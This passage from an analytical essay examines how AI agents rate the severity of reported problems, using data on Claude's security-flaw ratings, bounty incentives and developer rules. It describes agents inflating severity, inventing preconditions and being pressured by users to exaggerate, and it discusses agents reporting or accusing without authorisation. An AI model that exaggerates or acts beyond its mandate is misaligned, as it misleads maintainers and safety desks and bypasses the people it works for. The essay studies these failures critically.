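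An honest agent can make its severity claims more credible by attaching evidence that the recipient can check, stating the preconditions, and pointing to a record of its earlier ratings and the verdicts on them. If an agent writes "Medium, because the attacker needs an account," a maintainer can test that claim, and finding it accurate gives them a reason to open the agent's next report.

### One agent, many users

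A person who exaggerates mainly damages their own reputation, but the same agent may write to thousands of recipients for thousands of users, and recipients will judge it as one reporter. Suppose an agent files 1,000 reports, of which 100 describe High problems, and labels all 1,000 correctly. Then the users behind 90 of the milder reports persuade it to write High. There are now 190 High labels, and 47% of them are wrong. Each of those 90 users may have gained a little, but recipients now have much less reason to trust the High label on reports from the 100 users with serious problems.

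No single user has a reason to prevent this, so the agent has to act as if it were choosing a rule for all of them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, describes Claude as being in an "unusually repeated game", where dishonesty that seems harmless in one case can damage trust later. It also describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices".

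An agent's good record can also partly make up for a user's lack of history, but only if the recipient knows which agent wrote the report and can look up its record. Anthropic labels reports that originate from AI discovery, so maintainers at least know what kind of reporter they are dealing with.

### Crying wolf to the authorities

Banks have to tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the government fines a bank for missing a case but never for a false alarm.

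In an invented example, one transaction in ten is money laundering, and a bank's checks give the right signal 80% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 31% after a suspicious signal and 2.7% after a reassuring one. If the bank reports only the suspicious transactions, nearly a third of its reports involve laundering. Suppose that each report costs the bank $100 to file and that the government would uncover one in ten of the laundering cases the bank didn't report. If the fine for each uncovered case is more than $37,000, the bank saves money by reporting even the transactions that look innocent. Only 10% of its reports then involve laundering, and investigators know no more than they did before receiving them.

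Takáts found that American data fitted the theory. Over about ten years, fines and reports had risen, prosecutions had fallen, and estimates of the amount of laundering had stayed level. He proposed smaller fines and a fee for each report, because every report dilutes the others and the bank should pay for that. Falling prosecutions could have other causes, though, and later evidence from Italy points the other way. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections. The inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase wasn't confined to low-quality ones.

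An AI developer could easily recreate the bank's incentives by penalising an agent for every hazard it misses and never for a false alarm. But an agent can include its probability estimate in the report, whereas the bank in Takáts's model can only report or stay silent, so investigators can't distinguish its 31% cases from its 2.7% ones.

### The developers' rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues distinguish "principals", whom Claude acts for, from everyone else. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. More generally, it should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", which includes the person it reports to. Claude should also be calibrated, conveying neither more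 nor less confidence than it has. The constitution counts selective emphasis and technically true statements as possible forms of deception, although that passage is about the user.

These rules apply to sincere assertions. Claude may write a one-sided essay on request because the user knows that it isn't giving its own opinion. A report to a safety desk is different because the person who opens it can't tell that the severity rating was the user's idea. A complaint that the agent drafts for the user to sign and send is a grey area. The claims are the user's, so under the constitution the question is whether helping would cause harm. It seems fine for the agent to write a forceful letter, but not to include a fire that never happened.

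OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) focuses more on what an agent may do without asking. The agent and the user agree on a scope, which includes acceptable side effects and the points at which the agent must stop for approval. Sending an email counts as a side effect. The agent should prefer actions that cause little disruption to the user "as well as non-users", which gives the recipient's time some weight. It must also avoid a list of high-risk activities, including deception, unless applicable instructions authorise them. By itself, that clause protects recipients less than Anthropic's near-absolute rule, because it allows deception when authorised.

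The Spec also prohibits models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing as an example. These provisions are from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the rules on whistleblowing or scope. The August revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

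### A user who wants the ticket marked "critical"

An accountant's payroll software takes ten minutes to open. The supplier answers critical tickets within an hour and medium ones within two days. The accountant tells the agent to mark the ticket critical.

The agent should first ask why the fault matters today. Perhaps forty people won't get paid unless the payroll run finishes by five o'clock. That is a good reason to ask for a quick response, and the agent can give it without changing the severity rating: "Medium fault, no data lost. We need help before 5 p.m. because payroll closes then." The supplier may also define "critical" by the effect on the customer's business, in which case the accountant could be right and the agent should use the word.

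If there is no such reason, the agent shouldn't submit "critical" as its own assessment. It can write that the customer considers the fault critical and that its own rating is medium, since both statements are true. If the form only offers a drop-down menu for severity, the agent can fill in everything else and leave the severity to the accountant. It also shouldn't choose "medium" without telling the accountant, who is entitled to know what the agent is sending in their name.

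### A bounty that pays by severity

Curl's old bounty paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. If exaggeration gave a low-severity flaw a 5% chance of passing as critical, it would have been worth an extra $475 to the user on average. The user has a real interest in that money, and an agent that ignored money altogether would represent the user poorly.

The agent can pursue the money honestly by looking for every realistic way an attacker could use the flaw, demonstrating the worst of them, and pointing out any the maintainers have missed. It can also help the user file an appeal, like the one from the reporter of curl's stray-dot bug. But it has to include the preconditions it knows about, even those that lower the payment, because the maintainers need them to decide the payment properly. Leaving out that the attacker already needs administrator rights, for example,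 would mislead them as effectively as a lie.

The agent should tell the user this before it starts. Someone who expects $10,000 and receives $500 will reasonably want to know why their agent volunteered the weak points.

### A possible gas leak

An agent handles messages for the landlord of a block of flats. At eleven at night a tenant writes that the hallway "smells a bit funny, maybe gas?" There is no detector, and nobody else has complained. The agent estimates a 2% chance of a leak.

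An unlikely problem can still be worth reporting. Suppose an unnecessary visit costs $300, an explosion would do $5 million of harm, and an unreported leak has a 1% chance of exploding before someone else deals with it. If the chance of a leak is 2%, the expected loss from silence is 0.02 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $1,000. On these invented figures, a call is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above 0.6%.

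An agent can justify calling an emergency line without exaggerating. It can report low confidence together with high severity and high urgency: "Possible gas leak, unconfirmed. One tenant noticed a smell at 10:50 p.m. Nobody has checked." The dispatcher can then decide how to respond. If the agent wrote "gas leak confirmed", the dispatcher might send a crew that another building needed more.

The agent should alert the landlord and the tenant at once and give them the emergency number, because a person in the building can describe the smell and answer questions. It is harder to say what the agent should do if neither replies. OpenAI's rule requires it to stay within the agreed scope even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. If the landlord never authorised emergency calls, a strict reading allows the agent only to keep messaging them while they are asleep. It would be better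 for the landlord to give the agent standing permission during setup to call the gas service about any reported smell if nobody answers within, say, two minutes.

### Who should authorise a report

The user should approve most reports after seeing the recipient's name, the ratings, the evidence and any private information the message would reveal. Approving each message would be tedious for a company that reports hundreds of flaws, so it could approve a category of reports and have a specialist check them. Under Anthropic's policy, a human security researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before the company sends it. The company also tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings.

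Accusations against people need a stricter rule than reports of hazards. If the gas engineer finds nothing, the people in the building have lost half an hour, but if an agent wrongly tells the police that a bookkeeper is stealing, the bookkeeper may lose their job. False accusations can also outnumber true ones when few people are guilty. Suppose an agent reads the accounts of a million users, one in a thousand of whom is committing fraud. If it catches 90% of them and wrongly suspects 1% of the rest, it will accuse 900 guilty people and 9,990 innocent ones. A fraudster could also plant documents to make the agent accuse a rival.

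A person should decide whether to send an accusation, and the agent should give that person the evidence and an honest estimate of how likely the accusation is to be true. Similarly, OpenAI does not allow its models to blow the whistle on their own, but the company monitors for misuse and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

When the suspect is the user, they won't authorise a report, but the agent can raise the matter with them and refuse to continue. Askell and colleagues call this being a "transparent conscientious objector". Requiring the user's authorisation means some real crimes will go unreported. With error rates like those above, that still seems better than letting the agent send accusations that are wrong eleven times out of twelve, though the balance would change if agents became much more accurate and someone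 could verify the improvement.

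## How often AI agents rate problems too high

Nearly all published figures on how well agents rate the problems they report concern Anthropic's Claude models and security flaws in open-source software. The figures seem to contradict each other. In one count, outside experts agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating for 88% of findings. In another, only one of Claude's eight Critical ratings was upheld.

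### Anthropic's reviews of April and May 2026

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team looked for software flaws with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Each copy of the model received a program's source code and an instruction to find a vulnerability. It could run the program to test suspected flaws, and it finished with either a report or the conclusion that no flaw existed. Another copy then judged whether each report was "real and interesting", to filter out minor problems that would affect almost nobody. The team had professional contractors check the most severe findings before anyone wrote to the maintainers.

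By the time of the announcement, the contractors had reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly on 89% and were within one level on 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if those rates held for the remaining findings, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. Tom's Hardware objected in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super hacker, it's a sales pitch* that such a large claim rested on so few reviews.

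The contractors reviewed the findings that had seemed worst, so there is no particular reason to expect the same 89% rate among the rest. This selection is a bigger problem than the number of reviews, since a random sample of 198 would estimate a rate of 89% to within about four or five percentage points. The 89% figure also doesn't show whether the other 11% of ratings were too high or too low. Anthropic, which paid the contractors, was launching the model at the time and stood to gain from a high figure.

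Six weeks later, Anthropic published a much worse result in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on a programme that lets about fifty organisations use Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to scan open-source projects, where it produced 23,019 candidate findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real flaws, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and of high or critical severity.

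The remaining 658 consist of 165 false alarms and 493 real flaws that the reviewers considered medium or low. Among the findings it rated most serious, the model exaggerated severity about three times as often as it raised a false alarm. Every finding in this sample was already labeled High or Critical, so the reviewers had many chances to find over-rating and almost none to find under-rating. The figure is still useful to maintainers, who are likely to want to know how often a problem with this label deserves it.

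### The public ledger

Anthropic's ledger allows a more detailed comparison because it records Claude's rating of each flaw alongside any from an outside firm and the maintainer. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate findings from all its Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and fixed 629 of the flaws. Three of the totals, including the number of reports, had fallen since October. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings had turned out to duplicate the company's other findings.

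Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. No outside firm's rating exists for those. For 1,868 other findings in the ledger, Anthropic publishes Claude's first rating against the firm's:

| Claude's rating | Firm's rating: Low | Medium | High | Critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 27 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 34 |
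| Medium | 2 | 367 | 33 | 2 | 404 |
| High | 12 | 23 | 1,079 | 14 | 1,128 |
| Critical | 14 | 8 | 110 | 170 | 302 |
| Total | 55 | 402 | 1,222 | 189 | 1,868 |

The two ratings match for 1,643 findings, or 88.0%. Claude's is higher for 169 and lower for 56. On the scale from 1 to 4, Claude's signed bias is only +0.08 of a level, compared with +0.55 in the invented record of 200 reports, and its weighted kappa is 0.73, compared with 0.49. Its Critical ratings are less reliable than its High ones. The firms upheld 96% of its High ratings but 56% of its Critical ones, and they lowered most of the other Critical ratings to High.

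Anthropic also reports that 97.9% of the ratings fall within one level of the firm's, much as in April. An agent that rated every finding High would do almost as well, at 97.1%, because only the 55 Low findings are more than one level away. That agent would match the firm's rating exactly for 65% of the findings, so Claude's 88% does reflect some ability to tell mild flaws from serious ones.

### What the maintainers thought

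The firms' table leaves out ratings from the maintainers, who have to fix the flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined the maintainers' ratings in the ledger after an update in late August. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

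Garrity doesn't give the number of findings, but it must be at least 117 to produce both percentages. The percentages are totals for each side rather than a flaw-by-flaw comparison. They still imply that the maintainers moved at least 40% of the findings from High or Critical down to Medium or Low, and upheld at most 56% of Claude's High and Critical labels.

An earlier and smaller count came from Echo, which sells software supply-chain security. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic's findings had led to 88 published advisories by 22 May, and 27 of those had CVEs. Echo compared the model's ratings of the 27 with ratings from the affected maintainers and independent CVSS scoring:

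| | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 0 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Maintainers and independent scoring | 2 | 8 | 16 | 1 |

The ratings disagreed for 14 of the 27. The model rated 13 of these too high and one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq, too low. Seven of its eight Critical ratings were too high. On average, its ratings were 0.56 of a level too high, which happens to be almost exactly the bias in the invented record.

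The sample of 27 is small, but chance is unlikely to explain why so few Critical ratings were upheld. If maintainers upheld Critical labels as often as the firms in the ledger table did, the probability of their upholding at most one of eight would be only about 1.5%.

Both companies stand to gain from this result because they sell help with deciding which flaws matter. But their counts come from records that others can check, and Stenberg, whose project, curl, sells no such product, has a similar impression. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for an October 2026 talk, Stenberg (2026) calls the AI-written reports curl receives "polished, professional, often wrong about security".

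### Why the figures disagree

| Count | Judges | Rated high or critical by Claude | By the judges | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, April: 198 reports | Contractors | not given | not given | 89% |
| Anthropic, May: 1,752 findings | Mostly outside firms | 100% | 62% | not given |
| Echo, to 22 May: 27 CVEs | Maintainers and independent scoring | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Garrity, September: number not given | Maintainers | 92% | 51% | not given |
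| Anthropic, November: 1,868 findings | Outside firms | 77% | 76% | 88% |

The strangest discrepancy is between Anthropic's own figures for May and November, because outside firms did most or all of the judging both times. In May they upheld 62% of Claude's High and Critical labels, or 69% excluding false alarms. In the November table they upheld 1,373 of 1,430, or 96%.

Claude may have got better at rating flaws in between, but the main reason is probably how findings are selected for the table. The ledger lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes high and critical ones. If a firm lowers a finding's rating to Medium, Anthropic is less likely to report it soon, so it is less likely to appear.

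The numbers support this explanation. By May the reviewers had marked down 493 real flaws from High or Critical to Medium or Low. The November table contains only 57 such cases, even though the firms had been reviewing findings for another five months. Unless they later changed their minds about hundreds of flaws, most of the original downgrades are missing from the table. Anthropic notes that the table covers only findings in the ledger, but a reader who takes 88% as Claude's general accuracy will overestimate it. The 198 reports from April may have a similar problem.

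The table also omits false alarms, and it has no column for real mistakes that pose no danger. Anthropic's true positives include flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside what the project tries to defend against. The curl team would call many of those "just a bug".

Selection also skews the maintainers' figures, in both directions. Maintainers don't publish advisories for reports they have dismissed, which hides some of the worst exaggerations. But Claude had rated nearly all of these findings high or critical, and a Critical rating can't be too low because it is the highest one. Claude rated 30% of Echo's CVEs Critical, compared with 16% of the findings in the November table. A sample with so many Critical ratings will show more over-rating than a typical batch of Claude's findings.

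Who judges the severity also matters. The outside firms work for Anthropic. Maintainers know their software better, but they may prefer a lower rating because a critical flaw is embarrassing and means urgent work. For example, Claude rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO Critical, while an outside firm rated it High and the maintainers rated it Medium.

The firms may also have been influenced by the rating they were checking. According to Anthropic's May update, the reviewers reproduce each problem and then re-assess its severity, which suggests that they start from Claude's report. Anthropic's accounts of the process don't mention hiding the rating from them. A reviewer who has just read "High" above a competent technical analysis may well choose High in a borderline case, which would raise agreement without making the rating more accurate.

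Some of the disagreement could come from different definitions. One rater might have scored the reasonable worst case and another the typical case. In June, Garrity (2026) complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger has ratings from three sources but none of the CVSS answers behind them. Without those answers, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from bad judgement by the model and how much from raters scoring different things.

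The May figure is probably the best guide for a maintainer who receives a report that Claude has rated High or Critical, because it includes the false alarms and doesn't depend on what Anthropic chose to report afterwards. It implies roughly a 60% chance that an informed reviewer would agree with the rating. The actual chance may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic didn't choose the 1,752 findings at random and the maintainers in Garrity's count were stricter than the firms. Critical ratings deserve more doubt, because the firms upheld only a little over half of them, even in a table that favours agreement.

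### Other testers and other developers

Anthropic invited XBOW, a company that tests websites by attacking them with AI, to try Mythos Preview before its release. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, Ziegler (2026) reports that ten XBOW experts were impressed by the model's ability to find flaws but had mixed views of its judgement. They found that it "tends to overstate the practical relevance of its findings", though it could also be too literal and conservative. Ziegler doesn't say how often it overstated them, so this is a qualified opinion rather than another measurement. The opinion also suits XBOW's business, because the company sells a system that checks on a live website whether a suspected flaw matters.

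Figures for other developers' agents are scarcer. *Codex Security now in research preview*, OpenAI's announcement of an agent that looks for flaws in customers' code, reports that the rate of findings with over-reported severity fell by more than 90% during a trial. It doesn't give the starting rate or explain who decided that a rating was too high. The agent might still over-rate nearly 6% of its findings if it had over-rated 60% at first, or less than 1% if it had over-rated 10%. Rating everything lower could also produce such a reduction, and OpenAI gives no figure for findings that became under-rated. The security firm Trail of Bits has a public dashboard of 2,036 potential bugs found with AI, but it shows only one severity label for each, so there is no second rating to compare it with.

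Academic studies cover more models but usually give them an easier task. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Llama and DeepSeek models score more than 31,000 CVEs from their published descriptions. ChatGPT-5 was the most precise, and performance varied between the CVSS questions. When a flaw has a published description, someone has already accepted it as real and summarised what matters, whereas an agent reporting its own discovery has to do both itself. *Narratives Mislead* is closer to real triage because its models rated full bounty reports.

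Ullah and colleagues add that accurate predictions of published CVSS scores mostly show that a model can learn how the scores work, not that it judges severity better than an analyst would. None of the 23 studies they reviewed ran a controlled comparison that measured analysts' decisions as the outcome.

Agents that review code could provide more evidence, because they comment on large numbers of proposed changes and often attach a severity label, but researchers tend not to score them on whether those labels are correct. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), each finding has one of four severity levels, and a critical finding counts eight times as much as a low one in the weighted score. This rewards a model for finding serious problems, not for labeling them correctly. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measures how often agents catch 174 known defects and what share of their comments are useful.

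All of Anthropic's figures come from a process with several filters, and reports from elsewhere can be far worse. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes 55 CVEs that came from a single online code repository. The security company JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented ones still reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10.

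However, AI agents sometimes lower severity ratings. Markovic (2026), in *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded once an AI agent checks*, describes an agent that re-examined 9,967 High-rated findings about companies' cloud systems. The agent could look at the surrounding system as well as the item that triggered each finding. It changed 75% of the ratings, mostly downwards. An AI made the second judgement too, so this doesn't prove that the lower ratings were right.

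### Problems that agents rate too low

Claude rated 56 of the 1,868 findings in the November table lower than the outside firms did, a third as many as it rated higher. Most were off by one level, but the firms rated five flaws Critical that Claude had called Medium or Low. Under-rating was more common here than among the people who report to curl, where Stenberg found it "basically unheard of".

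The published counts are also poorly suited to finding flaws that Claude rated too low. In May, 73% of Claude's candidate findings had a Medium or Low label, but only 23% of the findings in the November table did. The firms raised 38 of those 438 findings (8.7%) to High or Critical. If the same were true of all 16,817 candidates labeled Medium or Low in May, nearly 1,500 serious flaws would be among the candidates that reviewers are least likely to reach. The real number is probably smaller, because some candidates aren't real flaws and a finding that a firm upgrades is more likely to enter the ledger than one it leaves at Low. Nobody can know without checking a sample of the candidates.

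Rating flaws one at a time can also understate the danger they pose together. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions that two companies with early access, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, saw Mythos Preview chain low-severity bugs into high-severity attacks. A maintainer would be wrong to put off fixing all the bugs in such a chain, even if each was correctly rated low.

Ziegler's tests include a different kind of under-rating. XBOW asked several models whether certain scripts were safe to run against a customer's website, using borderline cases its staff had labelled by hand. Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time and an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, 81.2%. Some scripts complied with the wording of the safety rules but not their intent, and Mythos Preview judged them by the wording. A model that does this will sometimes call a risky action safe, even if it exaggerates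 the flaws it finds in other people's code.

### Reports about other kinds of problem

Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for agents that report dangerous products, gas smells or suspicious payments. The lessons about selection should apply here too. For example, if a manufacturer counted only the agent reports that led to a recall, the agents would look much more accurate than they are.

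The error rates for software may not apply to other kinds of problems. An agent that finds a software flaw can often run the program and watch it fail, whereas an agent handling a heater complaint may have only one photograph and an annoyed customer's description. The second agent could easily make larger errors, and it might rate the problem too low, particularly if the customer mentions scorch marks only in passing. A safety desk that had read about Claude's record with software might decide to lower every agent's ratings by one level. It has no evidence that this would make the ratings more accurate, and it could be a serious mistake when there is a possible fire.

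## Why severity ratings run high

An agent that fills gaps in its evidence with the worst possibility will rate problems too severely, even if it has no reason to exaggerate. Source code, for example, shows what a program can do, but often not how people set it up or who can reach it. Similarly, a photograph of a heater's scorched plug doesn't show whether the heater has a fuse that would cut the power before a fire could start.

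### Preconditions that the agent missed

Temporal is a free program that runs long jobs with many steps, such as processing an order. Several teams or customers can share one installation, each with jobs in a separate area called a namespace. In March 2026 Mythos Preview read Temporal's code and noticed that, for requests affecting a batch of jobs, the server checked the namespace's ID but not its name. A user could therefore name another customer's namespace in the request, and the server would carry it out with its own administrator rights. Claude rated the flaw Critical. According to Anthropic's published record of the finding, *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), nobody had yet reproduced the attack on a running server.

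Temporal's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10, which is Low. OSV's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the attacker needs an account with write access to a namespace on the same installation and must know or guess the victim's job identifiers. The software company SUSE adds that the server's internal components must have authority over other namespaces. They have it only in some setups, for example when the operator runs a service called the internal frontend. Claude's report explains that this service grants administrator rights to every request, but doesn't mention that some operators may not be running it or that the attacker needs the job identifiers.

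Re-scoring the flaw under CVSS 4.0 shows roughly how much each precondition matters. Temporal rated the attack as complex and as dependent on conditions at the target. Either rating alone lowers the score from 5.3 to 2.3. If neither applied and the attacker didn't need an account, the score would be 6.9.

Even 6.9 is only Medium, so the missed preconditions can't fully explain a Critical rating. Temporal also rated the damage as low, because an attacker could disrupt or delete jobs but not read any data. Claude presumably assumed greater damage, such as an attacker deleting every customer's jobs, which would be difficult because the attacker has to know the identifier of each one.

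Claude rated the flaw before Temporal had published anything, but Anthropic didn't send the report until 8 May. Temporal's score had been public since 1 April, according to MITRE's *Cross Namespace Access via Batch Operation* (2026). Garrity found several flaws in Anthropic's ledger that had been fixed before they were reported, and used this one as the example. An agent that searched the public catalogue just before sending the report would have found Temporal's score and the reasons for it. Anthropic now lists the flaw as Low.

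The MinIO flaw has simpler preconditions. Claude rated it Critical, an outside firm High and the maintainers Medium. MinIO is a storage system that can spread files over many servers, and a mistake in how the servers talk to each other let a request read files outside the storage folders. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026), the attacker first needs a token signed with the root password, the secret the servers use to recognise each other. The attacker can then read files but not change them.

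The CVSS 3.1 formula shows what each of these facts does to the score:

| Assumption about the attack | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No token needed, attacker can read, alter and disable | 9.8 | Critical |
| No token needed, attacker can only read | 7.5 | High |
| Root token needed, attacker can read, alter and disable | 7.2 | High |
| Root token needed, attacker can only read | 4.9 | Medium |

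Medium is the right level given both facts, and a rater who missed one would arrive at High. Nobody has published the reasoning behind Claude's rating or the firm's, so it isn't clear which facts they missed, if any. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026) records that the company withdrew its report in August without giving a reason, but the vulnerability search site Vulners still has a copy of the three ratings.

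There is also a case for rating the MinIO flaw above Medium, because someone with the root token already controls the storage system but not the machine underneath it, and the flaw can expose that machine's files. Many operators run MinIO in a container, a sealed-off environment on a larger machine, and the official container used to run with full administrator rights by default. On those machines, the attacker could read any file on the host, including keys to other systems that would still work after the operator changed MinIO's root password.

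Help Net Security chose these two cases to illustrate the problem and concludes that preconditions and deployment assumptions are hard to determine from source code. That fits Temporal, where the answer depends on how each operator sets up the server, but it fits MinIO less well because the token requirement is in the code.

### Preconditions that the agent invented

An agent can also make something harmless look dangerous by assuming a precondition. A developer who writes as defnull describes several such reports in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*. According to one report, a web application that serves files from a public folder might let a visitor download the computer's list of user accounts if somebody placed a link to that list in the folder. Another report claimed that an internal function would fail on malformed text, but its demonstration called the function directly,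 bypassing the checks that usually run first.

Another report warned that an attacker who had already stolen the key a server uses to sign its cookies could forge a cookie to run code on that server. This seems less absurd than the other reports, because a stolen signing key normally lets an attacker impersonate users, and taking over the whole server would be considerably worse. Defnull makes an exception for flaws that greatly increase the impact of another common bug, but thinks even those rarely need a private report and a CVE.

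Defnull suggests removing the assumed breach and rating what is left. In the public folder example, nothing is left, because the application is doing what its owner asked. In defnull's experience, such reports are most common when someone asks an AI to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. Defnull doesn't count the reports, so the post shows how invented preconditions work but not how common they are.

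Little CMS is a library that translates colours between devices such as screens and printers. The project's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) describes how the maintainer set a trap for careless reporters by adding a comment to harmless code: "This can potentially be an overflow." An overflow happens when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. It couldn't happen here because another part of the program had already checked the data. Within days the maintainer started receiving reports of a "high importance vulnerability", with no analysis and no steps to reproduce it.

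The maintainer doesn't say how many reports came in, and only infers that AI wrote them. Still, the people or programs behind them rated a flaw that existed only in a comment as high severity, and apparently hadn't looked for the check that made the code safe.

### Mistaking a reporter's story for evidence

Ordinary bug reports also contain many sentences about what could happen. *Narratives Mislead*, from October 2026, examines how language models interpret them. The researchers collected 4,281 reports that the bounty platforms HackerOne and Huntr had published by March 2024, and set aside 240 of the Huntr reports for testing. For each of these, the vendor and the reporter had agreed on a full set of CVSS answers. By those answers, 43 of the flaws were Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium, 25 Low and one harmless.

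Eight models then scored the 240 flaws from the text of the reports. The prompts varied in whether they included a worked example and instructions to reason step by step, which made 30 combinations of model and prompt. The best combinations picked the right level 49.6% of the time, compared with 39.2% for labelling every flaw Medium.

Across all combinations, the models rated between 45% and 91% of the flaws too high, and at most 48% too low. Between 5% and 42% of the ratings were wrong by two levels or more. The models did worst on the mildest flaws. When the prompt included a worked example, none recognised more than one of the 25 Low reports. Training small models on the other 4,041 reports raised the best result to 56.3%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the test results, so the true figure is probably lower.

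The paper gives a good reason why Low ratings are difficult to justify. A model can justify a High rating with one plausible way for an attacker to do serious harm, but for a Low rating it has to rule out every more harmful attack. Reports seldom contain the facts it would need to do that.

The researchers compared the models' explanations with the agreed answers for four reports. They found three kinds of mistake, each of which raised the score.

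The models treated possible harm as if the report had demonstrated it. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned that the attacker could, for example, plant a program to control the server. The agreed answer was that the flaw itself disclosed no data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as high, because an attacker who controlled the server could then read its data.

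The eight models also confused the size of the harm with its scope. In CVSS 3, scope depends on whether an attack reaches anything outside the security authority that governs the vulnerable program. The specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that compromises all the computer's system files. That attack stays within scope because Word and those files are under the same authority, but all eight models said it did not. A newer model answered correctly, though it may have memorized the example.

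Finally, the models filled in missing information with the worst case, often describing a report as incomplete and then raising its severity. This isn't always a mistake, since NVD does the same when a published flaw lacks details, and FIRST asks raters to assume a reasonable worst case. Ratings from a model that follows these conventions will look inflated to people who know the missing facts.

The evidence that these three mistakes explain the over-rating is fairly thin. It comes from four reports, and the other 236 support it only indirectly, through the direction of the errors and the types of flaw the models rated least accurately. Those were flaws whose severity depends on context, such as a website that accepts any uploaded file. The eight models are also old by now, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, is from January 2025.

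### Rewriting four reports

The researchers tested a possible remedy in a small trial with newer models. A model sorted four reports into fixed fields for the vulnerable component, who can reach it, the preconditions, the capability an attacker gains, what the demonstration did, and what remains unknown. The reporter's claims about wider consequences went into a separate field that didn't count towards the score. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 then scored both the original and the structured versions. Opus could also run calculations and consult the CVSS specification.

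One report described a website that let people change an account's email address without entering the password. Opus reasoned from the original text that an attacker could change the address, reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. Opus scored the flaw 6.1 from the original and 4.2 from the structured version. Its scores for two other reports also fell, from 9.1 to 7.5 and from 9.8 to 7.8.

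The result depended partly on wording. An earlier rewrite of the email report, which said outright that the reporter hadn't claimed an account takeover, had lowered the score to 2.4. Structure can also make a rating too low. Haiku scored the file-overwriting flaw at 4.0 because the demonstration had only created a harmless file, though a real attacker could do more.

It is also unclear which scores were right, since Huntr's and NVD's differed for three of the four reports. The vendor and reporter on Huntr had agreed on 8.1 for the email flaw, but NVD gave it 3.5, so Opus's first answer was too low by Huntr's score and too high by NVD's. The 8.1 depends on the same account takeover that the reporter never claimed. If vendors often accept such assumptions, some of the 240 agreed ratings are inflated too, and the models exaggerate even more than the study suggests.

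An agent that passes on a complaint about a heater faces a similar difficulty when the customer writes that the whole family could have died. The agent could put that sentence in a separate field and base its severity rating on the scorch marks, the fuse and the temperature of the plug. Nobody has tested whether this would improve ratings of dangerous products.

### The same task with shorter descriptions

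Models also make mistakes when there is no dramatic story to mislead them. In the study by Jafarikhah and colleagues, the models worked only from CVE descriptions, which are usually much shorter than bounty reports, and answered the CVSS questions separately instead of giving an overall score. GPT-5 was right 89% of the time about whether a victim has to do something and 72% about what privileges the attacker needs. It was right 84.7% of the time about the complexity of the attack, but always answering "low" would have scored 83.9%.

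Some of the common errors raise the score. The models often missed that a victim had to take part, or said an attack worked over the network when the attacker needed access to the machine. The study attributes these errors to a preference for the most common answer. But the same preference lowers the score on the question about scope, where the most common answer is "unchanged". These errors are therefore weaker evidence of an upward tendency than the results on bounty reports.

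The models also tended to get the same CVEs wrong, and combining their answers barely helped. This suggests the descriptions lacked the necessary facts, as one would expect if missing context is a major cause.

According to *Narratives Mislead*, GPT-5 averaged about 79% across the questions in this study. With full reports, the best models chose the right level about half the time. This gap doesn't mean CVE descriptions are much easier to rate, because one wrong answer among eight can move a flaw up or down a level.

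### How rare problems inflate the High pile

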